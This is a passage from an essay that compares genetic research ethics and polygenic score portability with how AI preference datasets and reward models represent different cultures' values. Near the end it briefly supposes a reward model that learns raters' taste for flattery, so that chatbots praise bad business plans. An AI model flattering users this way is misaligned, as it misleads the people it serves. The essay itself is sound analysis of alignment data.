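The same problem arose on a larger scale in 1991, when Luca Cavalli-Sforza and other geneticists proposed the Human Genome Diversity Project. They wanted to collect DNA from several hundred populations around the world, especially isolated groups, which they feared would soon disappear or merge with their neighbours.

The Human Genome Diversity Project was partly an attempt to make genetics less focused on Europeans. Indigenous organisations nevertheless campaigned against it, and some called it the "vampire project". They objected that scientists seemed more concerned with preserving Indigenous people's DNA than with helping them survive. They also feared that companies would profit from the DNA. In 1995 the US government obtained a patent on a cell line from a Hagahai man in Papua New Guinea. The patent was separate from the project, and the government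 gave it up the following year, but it made the fear more credible.

The project's North American committee responded with a model protocol under which researchers would need agreement from a group as well as from each donor. Critics asked who could give that agreement, and whether a few leaders should be able to stop others from taking part. The project never got the funding for its original plan. Instead, a research centre in Paris made samples available from about 1,050 people in some 50 populations. Many of these people had given blood for earlier studies.

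Geneticists now routinely use that collection of samples. Bick and colleagues used it, with samples from another project, to define the ancestry groups in All of Us. The collection includes Indigenous peoples from Mexico, Colombia and Brazil but none from the United States, so refusing to take part can protect a group while making genetic tools less accurate for its members.

### The San code and the CARE principles

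In response to disputes like these, some Indigenous groups have written their own rules for researchers. The San, whose ancestors were among the earliest inhabitants of southern Africa, issued a research code in 2017. One reason was a 2010 study that examined the genomes of four San men in Namibia. The men had agreed to take part, but San leaders complained that the researchers hadn't consulted them and had published material they considered private and demeaning.

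The San Code of Research Ethics has five headings: respect, honesty, justice and fairness, care, and process. Researchers must submit their plans to the San for approval, explain them in plain language, and report back. They should also offer something in return, such as training or paid work as translators. The San Council can publicly name researchers who break the code, but the code isn't a law, so it works mainly because universities and funders don't want to be seen ignoring it.

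The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply similar ideas to data of any kind. They were a response to the FAIR principles for making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can meet all four standards even if the people it describes never wanted anyone to reuse it. The table gives examples of what CARE could require.

| Principle | For DNA | For language and values |
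|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Research on a disease that worries the community | A tool the community wants, such as speech recognition in its language |
| Authority to control | A community body approves each new use of the samples | A community body approves each model trained on the recordings |
| Responsibility | Researchers report their findings and train local scientists | Developers report how they used the recordings and train local engineers |
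| Ethics | The community helps decide what counts as harm | The community can object to a chatbot imitating its elders |

### Is inclusion enough?

These rules reflect an argument that recruiting people doesn't remedy underrepresentation if they get neither benefits nor control. Keolu Fox, a Native Hawaiian geneticist, applied this argument to All of Us in *The Illusion of Inclusion* (2020), warning that companies could profit from Indigenous people's DNA in open databases without giving anything back. On this view, underrepresentation is unfair because some people miss out on better medicine. Collecting their DNA doesn't correct that if the resulting drugs go to others, and it exposes them to new risks.

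Geneticists discovered the protective variants of the gene *PCSK9* in African Americans, for example, and the drugs that followed went on sale in the United States in 2015 at more than $14,000 a year. Few people in West Africa, where many African Americans' ancestors came from, could have paid that.

Alicia Martin, a geneticist at the Broad Institute, draws a different lesson from the same case in Harvard Gazette's *A genetic window on ‘All of Us’* (2026), arguing that a discovery made in one group can help everybody. This is a good reason for scientists to want diverse samples, but it leaves open when the people in those samples will be able to afford the drug.

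Another reply is that participants get something back. All of Us has returned more than 733,000 DNA results, and its supporters say these identified over 5,620 people with serious genetic risks that they or their doctors could act on. But individual results do little to give a community a say in the research. Giving researchers free access to the data doesn't fully solve this either. *The All of Us Evenings with Genetics Research Program* notes that scientists from underrepresented communities often lack the training and computing resources to use such databases.

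Stricter control also has drawbacks. When a Boston laboratory told Black patients that a harmless variant had caused their heart disease, they would have benefited from any large, open record of how common the variant was. If every community could withhold its data or approve each use separately, laboratories would find such mistakes more slowly. The case for openly sharing simple allele frequencies is strong because the benefit is direct and the risk is small. Fox's argument is more persuasive for commercial research and for studies of sensitive subjects such as migration or mental illness. A community could compromise by keeping control of the full genomes and publishing only the frequencies.

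### PRISM

PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, was the most ambitious attempt to recruit a wide range of people for research on values. They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific. Participants completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then had up to six conversations with language models, some about values or controversial subjects, and scored answers from up to four models at once on a scale from 1 to 100.

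PRISM links each score to a participant's profile, so researchers can see whose preferences differ. Most preference datasets treat raters as interchangeable. But many of PRISM's 75 countries had only a few participants. Agarwal and colleagues report that more than 65% of participants were white. Nine participants were from India, nine from Japan, one from Brazil, one from Malaysia and none from Zimbabwe. India's share was 0.6%, a representation ratio of about 0.03, compared with 0.16 among HelpSteer3's general English raters.

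### PLURAL

Recruiting enough people in every country would be slow and expensive, so in July 2026 Agarwal and colleagues released PLURAL, which reuses answers from the joint World Values Survey and European Values Study. They sorted the questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people should behave or what they should aim for. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and personal practices, such as how often someone attends religious services.

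They then chose 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education. For each person and each group of questions, a language model used the person's answers and demographic details to write five requests for advice that such a person might make. Each request came with two answers, one that the person would supposedly prefer and one that they would reject. A second step expanded the answers to the length that chatbots usually give. This method yields 205 comparisons per person, or 410,000 in total, fewer than the about 500,000 that Agarwal and colleagues report.

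The choice of countries leaves large gaps. The team picked most of them by rotating through eight cultural groups, so Iceland and New Zealand are included. But Zimbabwe is the only country from sub-Saharan Africa, and no Arab country is included. The method could be extended to all 92 countries in the survey.

The generated comparisons retain much of the information in the survey. In a test with five countries, a program given a person's survey answers identified their country 89.4% of the time, and one given only the generated answers did so 78.0% of the time. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Variation among people in the same country also stayed about the same.

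Agarwal and colleagues next used direct preference optimisation to train a separate copy of a small Llama model for each of the five countries. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas about topics such as competition and hierarchy, and had another language model score the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions. They compared these scores with those from GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. Training reduced the average distance from the target country's scores by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model the user's country reduced the distance by at most 6.3%.

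The underlying numbers are less impressive. The average error for India fell from 1.304 points to 0.943, but the five countries' scores differ from one another by only 0.494 points on average. The trained model was still almost twice as far from India as these countries typically are from each other. Part of that distance may come from comparing a language model's scores with managers' answers to a questionnaire.

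The five trained models also differed by an average of only 0.089 points. If a model trained on another country differed from the Indian model by about that much, its error for India would be at most 1.03, so it would have achieved at least three-quarters of the same improvement without any Indian data. Much of what the models learned was probably a shift common to all five countries. Supervised fine-tuning preserved more of the differences between countries (30%, compared with 18%), so the training method seems partly responsible for the models' similarity.

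People in three countries also compared answers from the trained and original models. They chose the trained model's answer as more typical of their country's values 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan. The figure was 58% in Brazil, which could have been chance. The team had picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so these percentages don't show how often users would notice a difference in ordinary conversations.

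The evaluators weren't typical of their countries either. Of the 68 Indian evaluators, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. Asking them what is common in India, instead of what they believe, reduces this problem but may reward stereotypes. One evaluator described an answer as "quintessentially Indian" because it suggested a WhatsApp group for planning a family reunion, which reflects how Indian families communicate more than what they value.

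### Should models write people's preferences?

PLURAL's comparisons start from real survey answers, which seems to matter. Training a model on these comparisons reduced the error for India by 18.1%, while training on the same number based on invented Indian characters reduced it by 7.0%. The team also checked 50 comparisons by hand and judged 49 faithful to the respondent's answers.

But a survey answer leaves a lot for a model to fill in. In one of PLURAL's examples, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer advises against it, mainly because the worker could be fired and could complain through official channels instead. Survey respondents said only whether they had joined such a strike, might join one or never would. Nobody asked them about accidents, and someone who would never strike for higher pay might well strike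 after two accidents.

The instructions also tend to exaggerate people's views. They tell the model to avoid sounding neutral and to argue strongly for the respondent's position. A man who leans slightly towards obedience in children could therefore be represented by five passionate defences of it. The generating models were American, French and Chinese, and may have supplied arguments more typical of their own training data than of Zimbabwe. One of them placed a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal, but most mistakes of this kind would be harder to spot.

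An inexpensive improvement would be to show some of the comparisons to people like the original respondents and ask which answer they prefer. Developers could then measure how often the models' predictions are wrong, and for whom. Without this check, PLURAL is better evidence of the positions people take than of why they take them or how they would apply them.

### What 100 people can represent

Agarwal and colleagues chose 100 people per country because simulations showed that this was enough to match each country's mix of sex, age and education closely. Matching demographics doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of opinions, though. For a simple random sample, the usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error:

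standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of people who hold a view and n is the number sampled. If half a country holds a view and the sample has 100 people, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. In about 95% of such samples, support would fall between 40% and 60%. Matching the sample on demographics reduces the error a little if the view varies with age, sex or education.

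Small groups fare worse. If older women with little schooling make up 5% of a country, the sample has about five of them, and the standard error for a view that half of them hold is 22 points. Rare views can disappear entirely, by the same arithmetic as rare variants:

chance of missing a view = (1 − p)^n

If 2% of people hold a view, the chance that a random sample of 100 people includes none of them is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Among 50 such views, we would expect six or seven to be missing from the sample. A sample of 149 people would reduce the chance of missing any particular one to 5%.

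A country's 20,500 comparisons come from only 100 people, and generating more from the same people wouldn't help, just as sequencing someone's genome 200 times wouldn't reveal their neighbours' variants. Using more of the existing survey would help a great deal, since nearly every country in it has at least 1,000 respondents. With 1,000 people, the standard error for an evenly divided view falls to 1.6 percentage points, and the chance of missing a view held by 2% of people is almost zero. This would raise the cost of generating the text tenfold but require no new interviews.

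### Language data that communities run themselves

Some communities collect their own data and decide who may use it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, asked the public in 2018 to record themselves reading sentences in Māori. In ten days, about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech, which the station used to build speech recognition software. It turned down an American company that wanted to buy such recordings. Its licence draws on the Māori idea of guardianship. The station looks after the data for the people it came from, and any use should benefit Māori.

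Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers founded in 2019, works on African languages. Many of its members speak the languages they study, and people who translate or label text can become co-authors of the research. In 2021 it published a collection of news articles in ten African languages in which speakers marked the names of people, places and organisations. Masakhane usually publishes its data openly so that African researchers and companies can build on it, while Te Hiku restricts access to prevent outsiders from profiting at Māori expense. Both are reasonable ways to serve a community, so a developer who follows CARE would have to treat the two groups' data differently.

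Both projects are mainly about language. A radio archive in which elders tell stories and argue about local affairs probably contains more about values than a list of sentences to read aloud, but neither project set out to record what a whole population believes. The contributors are volunteers, and those who care enough about the Māori language to record it may have more traditional views than other Māori.

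It is also harder for communities to keep control of language data than of blood samples. The Havasupai could demand that a university return the samples in its freezers. OpenAI, however, trained Whisper, the speech recognition model it released in 2022, on more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio gathered from the internet. Te Hiku's staff objected, but the station's licence covered only its own recordings.

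### Who can consent on behalf of a culture?

The Havasupai have an elected council that can negotiate with a university, and the San have councils that review research. Most cultures have no comparable body. Nobody can sign an agreement on behalf of all Hindi speakers, Catholics or people in Lagos, and the obvious candidates to represent them are often unsuitable. A government may want a model to repeat its own policies, as China's does. Religious leaders may object to any record of how many of their followers disagree with them.

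Even a legitimate council doesn't speak for everyone. All of Us has 31,798 participants who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, and it doesn't require proof of tribal membership. Some may have joined against the wishes of their tribe's leaders. Letting leaders veto participation would deny these participants the chance to learn about their own health, but if leaders have no say, the tribe's other members may face the kind of harm that the Havasupai did.

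With values, a veto could also silence people. Suppose a council refuses to let a developer interview young women in its community about arranged marriage. The model will then learn about the custom from what is already online, most of which outsiders may have written, and the women's own opinions will be missing. A developer should therefore be able to interview adults who agree to it, as long as taking part doesn't put them in danger.

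A community's representatives have a stronger claim over material the group holds in common, such as recordings of ceremonies, and over products that use the group's name. If a company wants to sell a chatbot that gives advice "as a Havasupai elder", the consent of five members isn't enough, because users will take its answers as the tribe's views. Where no representative body exists, the company could consult several organisations that disagree with one another, publish their objections and avoid claiming that anyone approved the result on behalf of the whole culture.

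PLURAL raises a milder version of the same problem. Its respondents spoke to interviewers for a social survey, mostly before chatbots were widely used, and models have since written advice that these respondents would supposedly prefer. The data are anonymous, so the risk to any individual is small, but nobody could go back and ask for permission. Future surveys could ask respondents whether they would let developers use their answers to train AI.

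Developers need to ask permission before training, because withdrawal afterwards is much less effective. Arizona State University could return the blood samples it still had, but a company that deletes a recording from its files has no reliable way to remove everything a model has learned from it, or to recall copies that other people have downloaded.

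## How could one test whether learned values carry over between populations?

A developer could train a reward model on the preferences of people in one country and measure how well it predicts what individuals in other countries prefer. The results would show which missing groups the developer most needs to recruit. Nobody appears to have run this test on values, but geneticists have run the equivalent test on polygenic scores many times. Developers could copy the design of those studies and learn from them several ways to avoid misreading the results.

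### How much accuracy polygenic scores lose

Geneticists usually measure a score's accuracy as the share of a trait's variation that it explains. If a score explains 10% of the variation in height among Europeans and 4% among East Asians, it is 40% as accurate for East Asians as for Europeans.

Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019), in *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities*, tested scores for 17 body measurements and blood tests, derived from studies of Europeans, on other people in UK Biobank. Ying Wang, Jing Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, quote the average losses in accuracy as about 37% in people of South Asian ancestry, 50% in those of East Asian ancestry and 78% in those of African ancestry.

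A manuscript version of the 2019 paper gives the falls in accuracy as 1.7-fold, 2.5-fold and 4.9-fold, which correspond to losses of 41%, 60% and 80%. Both sets of figures could be right, because averaging percentage losses gives a different result from averaging fold changes. If one trait loses 50% of its accuracy (a 2-fold fall) and another loses 80% (a 5-fold fall), the average loss is 65%, but the average fall is 3.5-fold, or a loss of 71%.

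Martin and colleagues ran studies of the same size in Britain and Japan to check whether these losses meant that some populations are simply harder to predict. Each country's scores worked better in its own population, so much of the problem is the mismatch between the two groups.

### Why accuracy falls

When the body makes eggs or sperm, paired chromosomes swap sections, but these swaps seldom separate alleles that are close together. Nearby alleles therefore tend to be inherited together, an association called linkage disequilibrium. Geneticists measure it with r², which is 0 if knowing one allele doesn't help predict the other and 1 if it predicts the other perfectly.

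A GWAS relies on this pattern when it uses a nearby marker as a proxy for a causal variant, but the pattern depends on a population's history. Majara, Kalungi and colleagues (2023) note in *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* that the linked stretches are shorter in people of African ancestry, so a marker that works well in Europeans may be a poor proxy for the causal variant in Nigerians. In an example from Ying Wang and colleagues, a marker's r² with a causal variant is 0.8 in the population studied and 0.6 in another. The marker therefore explains 25% less variation in the second population (1 − 0.6/0.8), even though the causal variant has the same effect in both.

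Differences in frequency matter too. If a variant has frequency p, then

variation explained = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (effect per copy)²

A variant with a frequency of 40% in one population and 5% in another explains about a fifth as much variation in the second population. A GWAS is best at finding variants that are common in its own sample, so the variants in a score built from European data tend to be rarer elsewhere.

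Sometimes the difference goes the other way. One variant with a large effect on LDL cholesterol has a frequency of 3% in Europeans and 16% in people of African ancestry. Ying Wang and colleagues found that their cholesterol score kept 40% of its accuracy in people of African ancestry, but only 16% once they removed this variant.

A variant can also have different effects in different populations, perhaps because it interacts with other genes or with diet. Martin and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between the effects of variants on schizophrenia in East Asians and Europeans, but in their own comparison of Japanese and British people, the correlation for height was only 0.69. Finally, environments differ, and where food is scarce for some children and plentiful for others, nutrition explains more of the variation in height and genes explain less.

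Ying Wang and colleagues combined these causes in a formula, which in simplified form is:

share of accuracy kept ≈ (correlation of effects)² × (heritability in the new population / heritability in the original one) × (adjustment for linkage disequilibrium and frequency)

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences. Suppose the effects have a correlation of 0.9, heritability is 0.5 in the original population and 0.4 in the new one, and the adjustment is 0.8. The score then keeps 0.9² × (0.4 / 0.5) × 0.8, or about 52%, of its accuracy.

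The team applied the formula to eight traits and diseases in UK Biobank. Linkage disequilibrium and frequency explained about 86% of the loss in people of African ancestry, 57% in people of East Asian ancestry and 37% in people of South Asian ancestry. All these people lived in Britain, so the study probably understates the effect of environmental differences between continents.

In the team's simulations, increasing the GWAS from 100,000 to 300,000 Europeans made scores more accurate by the same proportion in every population. The larger sample did not make the scores more portable, because their accuracy in other populations stayed the same relative to their accuracy in Europeans.

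### Behaviour and blood tests

The closest genetic parallel to a learned value is a score for a behavioural or social trait, since values are more like behaviour than like a biological trait such as cholesterol. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) compared scores for about 50 traits and found that scores for behavioural and social traits generally carried over less well than scores for more directly biological traits. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (Saunders, Vrieze and Liu, 2026) tested scores for smoking and drinking on 217,812 participants in All of Us.

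| Share of accuracy that European scores keep | South Asian ancestry | East Asian ancestry | African ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 body measurements and blood tests (Martin and colleagues) | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| Eight traits and diseases (Ying Wang and colleagues) | 72% | 64% | 24% |
| Blood tests (Alemu and colleagues) | 65% | 62% | 36% |
| Cognition and education (Alemu and colleagues) | 43% | 15% | 12% |
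| Smoking and drinking (Saunders and colleagues) | – | 22.5% | 3.8% |

The studies used different methods, so the fairest comparison is between the two rows from Alemu and colleagues. The pattern has exceptions. Their psychiatric scores seemed to carry over best in UK Biobank, though the margins of error were very wide. In an American sample, the same scores were among those that carried over worst.

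Some of a score's accuracy in the population it was built from may come from factors that won't carry over to other populations. Alemu and colleagues also tested scores from studies that compare members of the same family, which removes most differences in family background. In people of African ancestry, the standard score for body mass index kept 5% of its accuracy, while the family-based score kept 34%. The standard score may have reflected circumstances that are correlated with certain alleles in Europe but not elsewhere.

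Broad population labels hide much of the variation in accuracy. Majara and colleagues found that accuracy differed as much between people with ancestry from different parts of Africa as between people from different continents outside Africa. A test of values that treated "Africa" or "Asia" as one population could miss similar variation.

### Does distance predict who gets a bad prediction?

One way to avoid ancestry labels is to measure each person's genetic distance from the people in the GWAS. Geneticists do this by placing everyone on a map where genetically similar people are close together. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) built scores for 84 traits from 371,018 white British people and applied them to 36,778 people in a Los Angeles research database. Accuracy fell with distance, with an average correlation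 of −0.95. Even among people of European ancestry, the scores were 14% less accurate for the tenth furthest from the British sample than for the closest tenth. They were about as accurate for that furthest tenth as for the closest tenth of Hispanic and Latino participants.

That correlation is so strong partly because of how the team defined accuracy. They used each person's DNA and the training data to calculate how reliable that person's score should be, assuming that variants have the same effects in everyone. The calculation leaves out differences in diet, income or medical care that could make a prediction wrong.

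*Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, by Joyce Wang, Neeka Lin and colleagues (2026), compared predictions with people's measured traits instead. They ran a GWAS of 336,923 white British participants in UK Biobank for each of 15 traits and tested the resulting polygenic scores on 69,500 other participants. On their scale of genetic distance, the average person in the GWAS is at 1, Han Chinese people in Beijing are at about 102 and Yoruba people in Nigeria are at about 193.

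The team measured accuracy for both groups and individuals. For groups, they sorted people by distance into 250 sets of 278 and calculated how much of the variation in each set the score explained. For individuals, they squared the difference between the predicted and actual values. For height, group accuracy fell fairly steadily with distance, as earlier studies had found, but distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individual error.

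Such a small figure means that distance hardly helps to predict how wrong a score will be for a particular person, but the score can still be much worse for a population. Suppose a score explains 10% of the variation in height in one group and 2% in another of the same size, a loss of 80%. If the total variation is 1 in each group, the average squared error is 0.90 in the first and 0.98 in the second. Within each group, however, some predictions are nearly perfect and others are far off, because most of what determines height isn't in the score. If the errors follow a bell curve, group membership explains only about 0.1% of the variation in squared error.

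Comparing genetic distance with poverty is more informative, because the same noise affects both measures. An index of neighbourhood deprivation explained between 0.02% and 0.53% of the variation in individual error, depending on the trait, and for most traits it explained more than genetic distance did. For 11 of the 15 traits, predictions were worse on average for people in more deprived areas, which a study that recorded only ancestry would have missed.

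The trends also differed by trait. Accuracy for weight was highest at intermediate distances, while accuracy for white blood cell count dropped almost to zero a short way from the GWAS sample. Joyce Wang and colleagues re-estimated the effects of variants in the closer part of their test sample. The direction changed for 31.7% of the effects on one type of white blood cell and 9.6% of the effects on triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The team suspects that variants involved in immunity change quickly because populations have faced different diseases.

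Whether predictions seem to get better or worse with distance from the original sample could depend on the measure. Far from the GWAS sample, the score for white blood cell count explained almost none of the variation within groups, yet its errors for individuals were smaller. This can happen if a trait varies less in some groups, because any reasonable guess will then be close.

The team predicted type 2 diabetes in anyone whose score was above a cut-off. The share of these people who had diabetes stayed about the same at medium and long distances, but the share of all diabetics who scored above the cut-off went up. The first figure would matter most to a hospital considering a risky treatment, and the second to one offering a cheap, safe check-up.

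### What could go wrong with a reward model

Each cause of lost accuracy in genetics has a rough counterpart in a reward model. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cause in genetics | Counterpart in a reward model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A marker tracks the causal variant less closely | A phrase is a poorer sign of what raters care about | "Talk to your parents first" appeals to raters in one country as good manners and in another as asking permission |
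| Important variants are rare in the GWAS sample | Important issues are rare in the training comparisons | Few American requests mention a dowry |
| A variant has a different effect | Raters give the same consideration a different weight | Obedience to parents matters more in one country than in the other |
| Environments differ | The same values lead to different advice | Suing a landlord is sensible only where courts are quick and cheap |

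These causes need different remedies. Comparisons in which good manners appear without permission, or the reverse, would help with the first, and more requests about neglected issues would help with the second. The third would require different weights for different users, and the fourth requires knowledge of local conditions more than knowledge of values.

For polygenic scores in people of African ancestry, the first two causes explain most of the loss. The third is probably more important for values, since people in different countries disagree about issues like obedience and divorce. If so, finding better markers would help less with values than it does in genetics.

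### A portability study for values

In the simplest test, the developer would train a reward model on the choices of most of the American raters in Community Alignment, the preference dataset from Zhang and colleagues, and keep the other American raters for testing. The developer would split the data by rater because training on some of a test rater's choices could inflate the model's accuracy on Americans relative to other populations.

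The test abroad should use the same requests and answers in every country. Otherwise, a model might look worse in India only because the Indian comparisons were harder. The survey that Zhang and colleagues ran before building their dataset used the same requests and answers everywhere, and professional translators put them into the local languages. If the countries had equal samples, about 1,000 people in each saw any given request. The survey's 60 requests are too few to train a reward model but enough for a first test. Each choice of one answer over three others provides three comparisons.

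Raw accuracy would still be misleading, because people in some countries may agree with one another more than people in others. Suppose that 90% of Americans and 60% of Indians prefer the same answer. A reward model that scores this answer higher is right about the majority in both countries, yet it matches 90% of individual Americans and only 60% of individual Indians. No model that gives everyone in India the same prediction could do better. A fairer measure is:

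share of possible accuracy = (model's accuracy − 50%) / (accuracy of always choosing the local majority's answer − 50%)

In this example, the result is 1 in both countries. If the model had preferred the other answer, its accuracy in India would be 40% and the result would be −1.

The local majority is easy to identify with 1,000 people but not with ten. If opinion is evenly divided, the larger side in a random group of ten will average 6.2 people, which makes the best possible accuracy look like 62% instead of 50%. To avoid this overestimate, researchers with small groups should use half of the raters to identify the majority's answer and the other half to measure how often people agree with it.

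The next step is to measure how far each person is from the raters in the training data. Cultural F_ST gives distances between countries, but a plot of five countries has only five points. It would be better to ask every participant about 30 questions from the World Values Survey and measure how far their answers are from the average American rater's, much as Joyce Wang and colleagues did with DNA. The survey questions should cover different subjects from the requests. If researchers measured distance by asking about divorce and then tested the model on advice about divorce, they would be using people's disagreement about divorce to predict the same disagreement.

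They could then fit an equation like this one separately for each topic:

a person's accuracy = baseline + a × cultural distance + b × age + c × education + d × income

The numbers a to d measure how much accuracy changes with each factor when the others stay the same. Plotting the results is also important, because a straight line would miss a pattern like the one for weight, where accuracy was highest in the middle of the range.

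This study would have an advantage over genetic studies of traits like height, which a person has only one of, because each rater can judge many pairs of answers. The raters in Community Alignment made about 65 comparisons each. If a model predicts 65% of someone's choices correctly, the standard error of that estimate is about 6 percentage points with 65 comparisons and about 15 points with ten comparisons on a single topic. Researchers would therefore need many raters to study each topic separately.

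Several checks would make the results easier to interpret:

- Some pairs should include an answer with a plain mistake, such as a sum that doesn't add up. If accuracy falls abroad on these pairs as well, the cause is probably translation or inattention.
- The developer should repeat the test with reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen, since reward models inherit values from the pretrained models they start from.
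- The test should also run in reverse, with a model trained on the same number of comparisons from Indian raters and tested on Americans. Martin and colleagues learned more from comparing Britain and Japan in both directions than they could have from one.

The choice of measure should depend on how the developer will use the reward model. The main question is whether people like the answer it scores highest if it will train a chatbot, and how many offensive answers it lets through if it will screen them out. In Brazil, a model could give its highest scores to answers people like and still let through many offensive ones.

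Cultural distance will probably explain little of the variation in accuracy between individuals, because most disagreement about values occurs within countries. Average accuracy could still fall sharply on a few topics, such as marriage or religion. A developer who found this could collect more comparisons on those topics instead of doubling the whole dataset. If education mattered as much as cultural distance, recruiting people who left school early in countries already covered might help more than adding graduates from another country.

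### How close existing studies come

The closest existing work is *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, by Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026). They used the PRISM conversations of participants from seven countries and kept 15% of each country's participants for testing. They started with two general reward models, an older one from the OpenAssistant project and a larger, newer one called Tülu 3, and trained a separate version of each for every country. The table shows how often the models picked the answer that the test participants preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

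| | Chile | South Africa | New Zealand | Australia | Mexico | Israel | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 54.5% | 64.1% | 56.6% | 59.6% | 51.6% | 63.0% | 60.4% |
| OpenAssistant after local training | 60.0% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 59.9% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| Tülu 3 | 63.6% | 63.4% | 61.6% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 62.7% | 68.8% |
| Tülu 3 after local training | 63.6% | 61.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% | 52.2% | 62.5% | 69.6% |

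The rows for the two general models are a rough test of portability. Tülu 3 did best in Canada and Australia and hardly better than guessing in Mexico, as one might expect if accuracy falls with distance from the United States. But it did better in Chile than in New Zealand, which doesn't fit that pattern. The samples are very small. A country needed just over 20 participants to qualify, and 15% of 30 people is four or five, so the Mexican result could reflect a few people with unusual or inconsistent tastes.

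The study also lacks a home population for comparison. Oh and colleagues describe the general models as trained on broad preference data, and they excluded American and British participants because they considered those groups the majority. Their main results test each national model only on its own country, so they don't show whether the Chilean model would have done just as well in Mexico. All the conversations were in English, which is not the first language of most Chileans or Mexicans.

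Local training raised the older model's average accuracy from 58.6% to 62.1%, but Tülu 3's only from 62.6% to 62.9%. The small gain for Tülu 3 might mean that people in these countries mostly want the same things from a chatbot, or that the national samples were too small to teach it anything. A study with more raters per country could distinguish between these explanations.

Oh and colleagues also proposed a new training method. It drops comparisons where the general model's preferences already match those of local people, and gives less weight to those where they differ most. With the best settings, this raised the older model's average to 63.4%, but it didn't clearly help Tülu 3. The team reduces the weight because a strong disagreement may come from a rater's mistake or an extreme opinion. But it may also reflect a real difference in values, and the method can't distinguish between these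 cases. A portability study should keep comparisons with strong disagreement at full weight, because they could be the best evidence of where a model fails.

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to rate nine models' answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. The dataset has 3,490 questions and about 31,700 answers. Training on the ratings usually improved the models. For example, on Chinese questions, the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7.28 to 7.61 out of 10, and Llama 3.1-8B rose from 3.78 to 4.88.

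However, only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese people did the main rating. Additional raters checked 75 questions each and agreed closely with them, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because many of the questions are about local foods, proverbs or customs, on which informed people should agree. They would probably disagree more about whether a son should obey his father. GPT-4o graded the trained models by comparing their answers with reference answers, so the scores mostly measure cultural knowledge.

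In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Llama on "native" comparisons, which used questions about the raters' own culture, "foreign" ones, which used questions about another culture such as Germany's, or a mixture. The mixture worked best for questions about the local culture. The raters were Chinese or Arab even for the foreign questions, so the experiment shows that varied questions help but doesn't test whether preferences from one population predict another's.

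Two other projects train reward models to judge whether an answer suits a culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a model to write out a culture's criteria before choosing between two answers, using comparisons from HelpSteer3, CARE and its own collection. The trained model performed more than 10% better on average than the model it started from. *CRISP* (2026) trained smaller reward models that beat larger general ones at choosing culturally appropriate answers. But an automatic evaluator supplied its training preferences, so its results depend on how accurate that evaluator is for each culture.

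An easy first step would be to reuse existing models. Agarwal and colleagues could score each of the five national models they trained on PLURAL against the other four countries' targets, which would show whether the Indian model suits India better than the Japanese model does. Oh and colleagues could do the same with their national reward models and the participants they kept for testing, although they would need more people for a reliable answer.

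### What high accuracy would mean

A model can predict people's judgements accurately even when those judgements are wrong. Suppose raters in every country prefer answers that flatter them. A reward model trained on American ratings would learn to favour flattery, and it would predict preferences in Brazil and India very well. It would pass the portability test, but chatbots trained with it would still learn to flatter users, for example by praising bad business plans.

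Low accuracy is just as ambiguous. If a reward model trained in one country fails to predict preferences in another, its training data may have left out something important, such as what a widow owes her children. Or the model may have learned to give low scores to insults against a minority, while most raters in the second country don't mind those insults. Retraining on local preferences would raise the model's accuracy in both cases, but in the second case it would also make a chatbot trained with the model more willing to insult that minority.

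## If a value is widely held, should a model learn it?

Learning that people hold a value helps a model understand them, but no survey can show whether the model should recommend it.

One question in the World Values Survey is whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. Zhou and colleagues report that 91% of New Zealanders answered "never", compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan, where most chose an answer between "never" and "always". A model that always answers "never" therefore matches Tajik opinion poorly. Training it on more Tajik answers would improve the match, but few people would think this made the model better.

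### The missing outcome measure

Geneticists can check a risk score for heart disease against medical records, but there is no equivalent record of which values are right. Developers can check only whether a reward model's scores match raters' judgments, and the raters may be wrong.

Researchers often use preferences to fill this gap. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. *The Specification Trap* (2025) explains why this falls short, starting from David Hume's observation that facts alone can't entail what ought to happen. Training data record what people chose, and people can make the same choice for different reasons. A rater may prefer an answer because it is wise, because it flatters her, or because she thinks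 the company wants it. Even if we knew all her reasons, we still wouldn't know whether they were good.

Medicine depends on value judgements too. A trial can show that a drug prevents heart attacks, and doctors add the judgement that preventing them is good. People rarely notice this judgement because nearly everyone agrees with it. It is easier to notice with deafness, which many deaf people don't regard as an illness. A genetic test can predict deafness accurately without showing that anyone should prevent it. Geneticists can usually agree in advance on which outcomes are bad, but people who disagree about values often can't.

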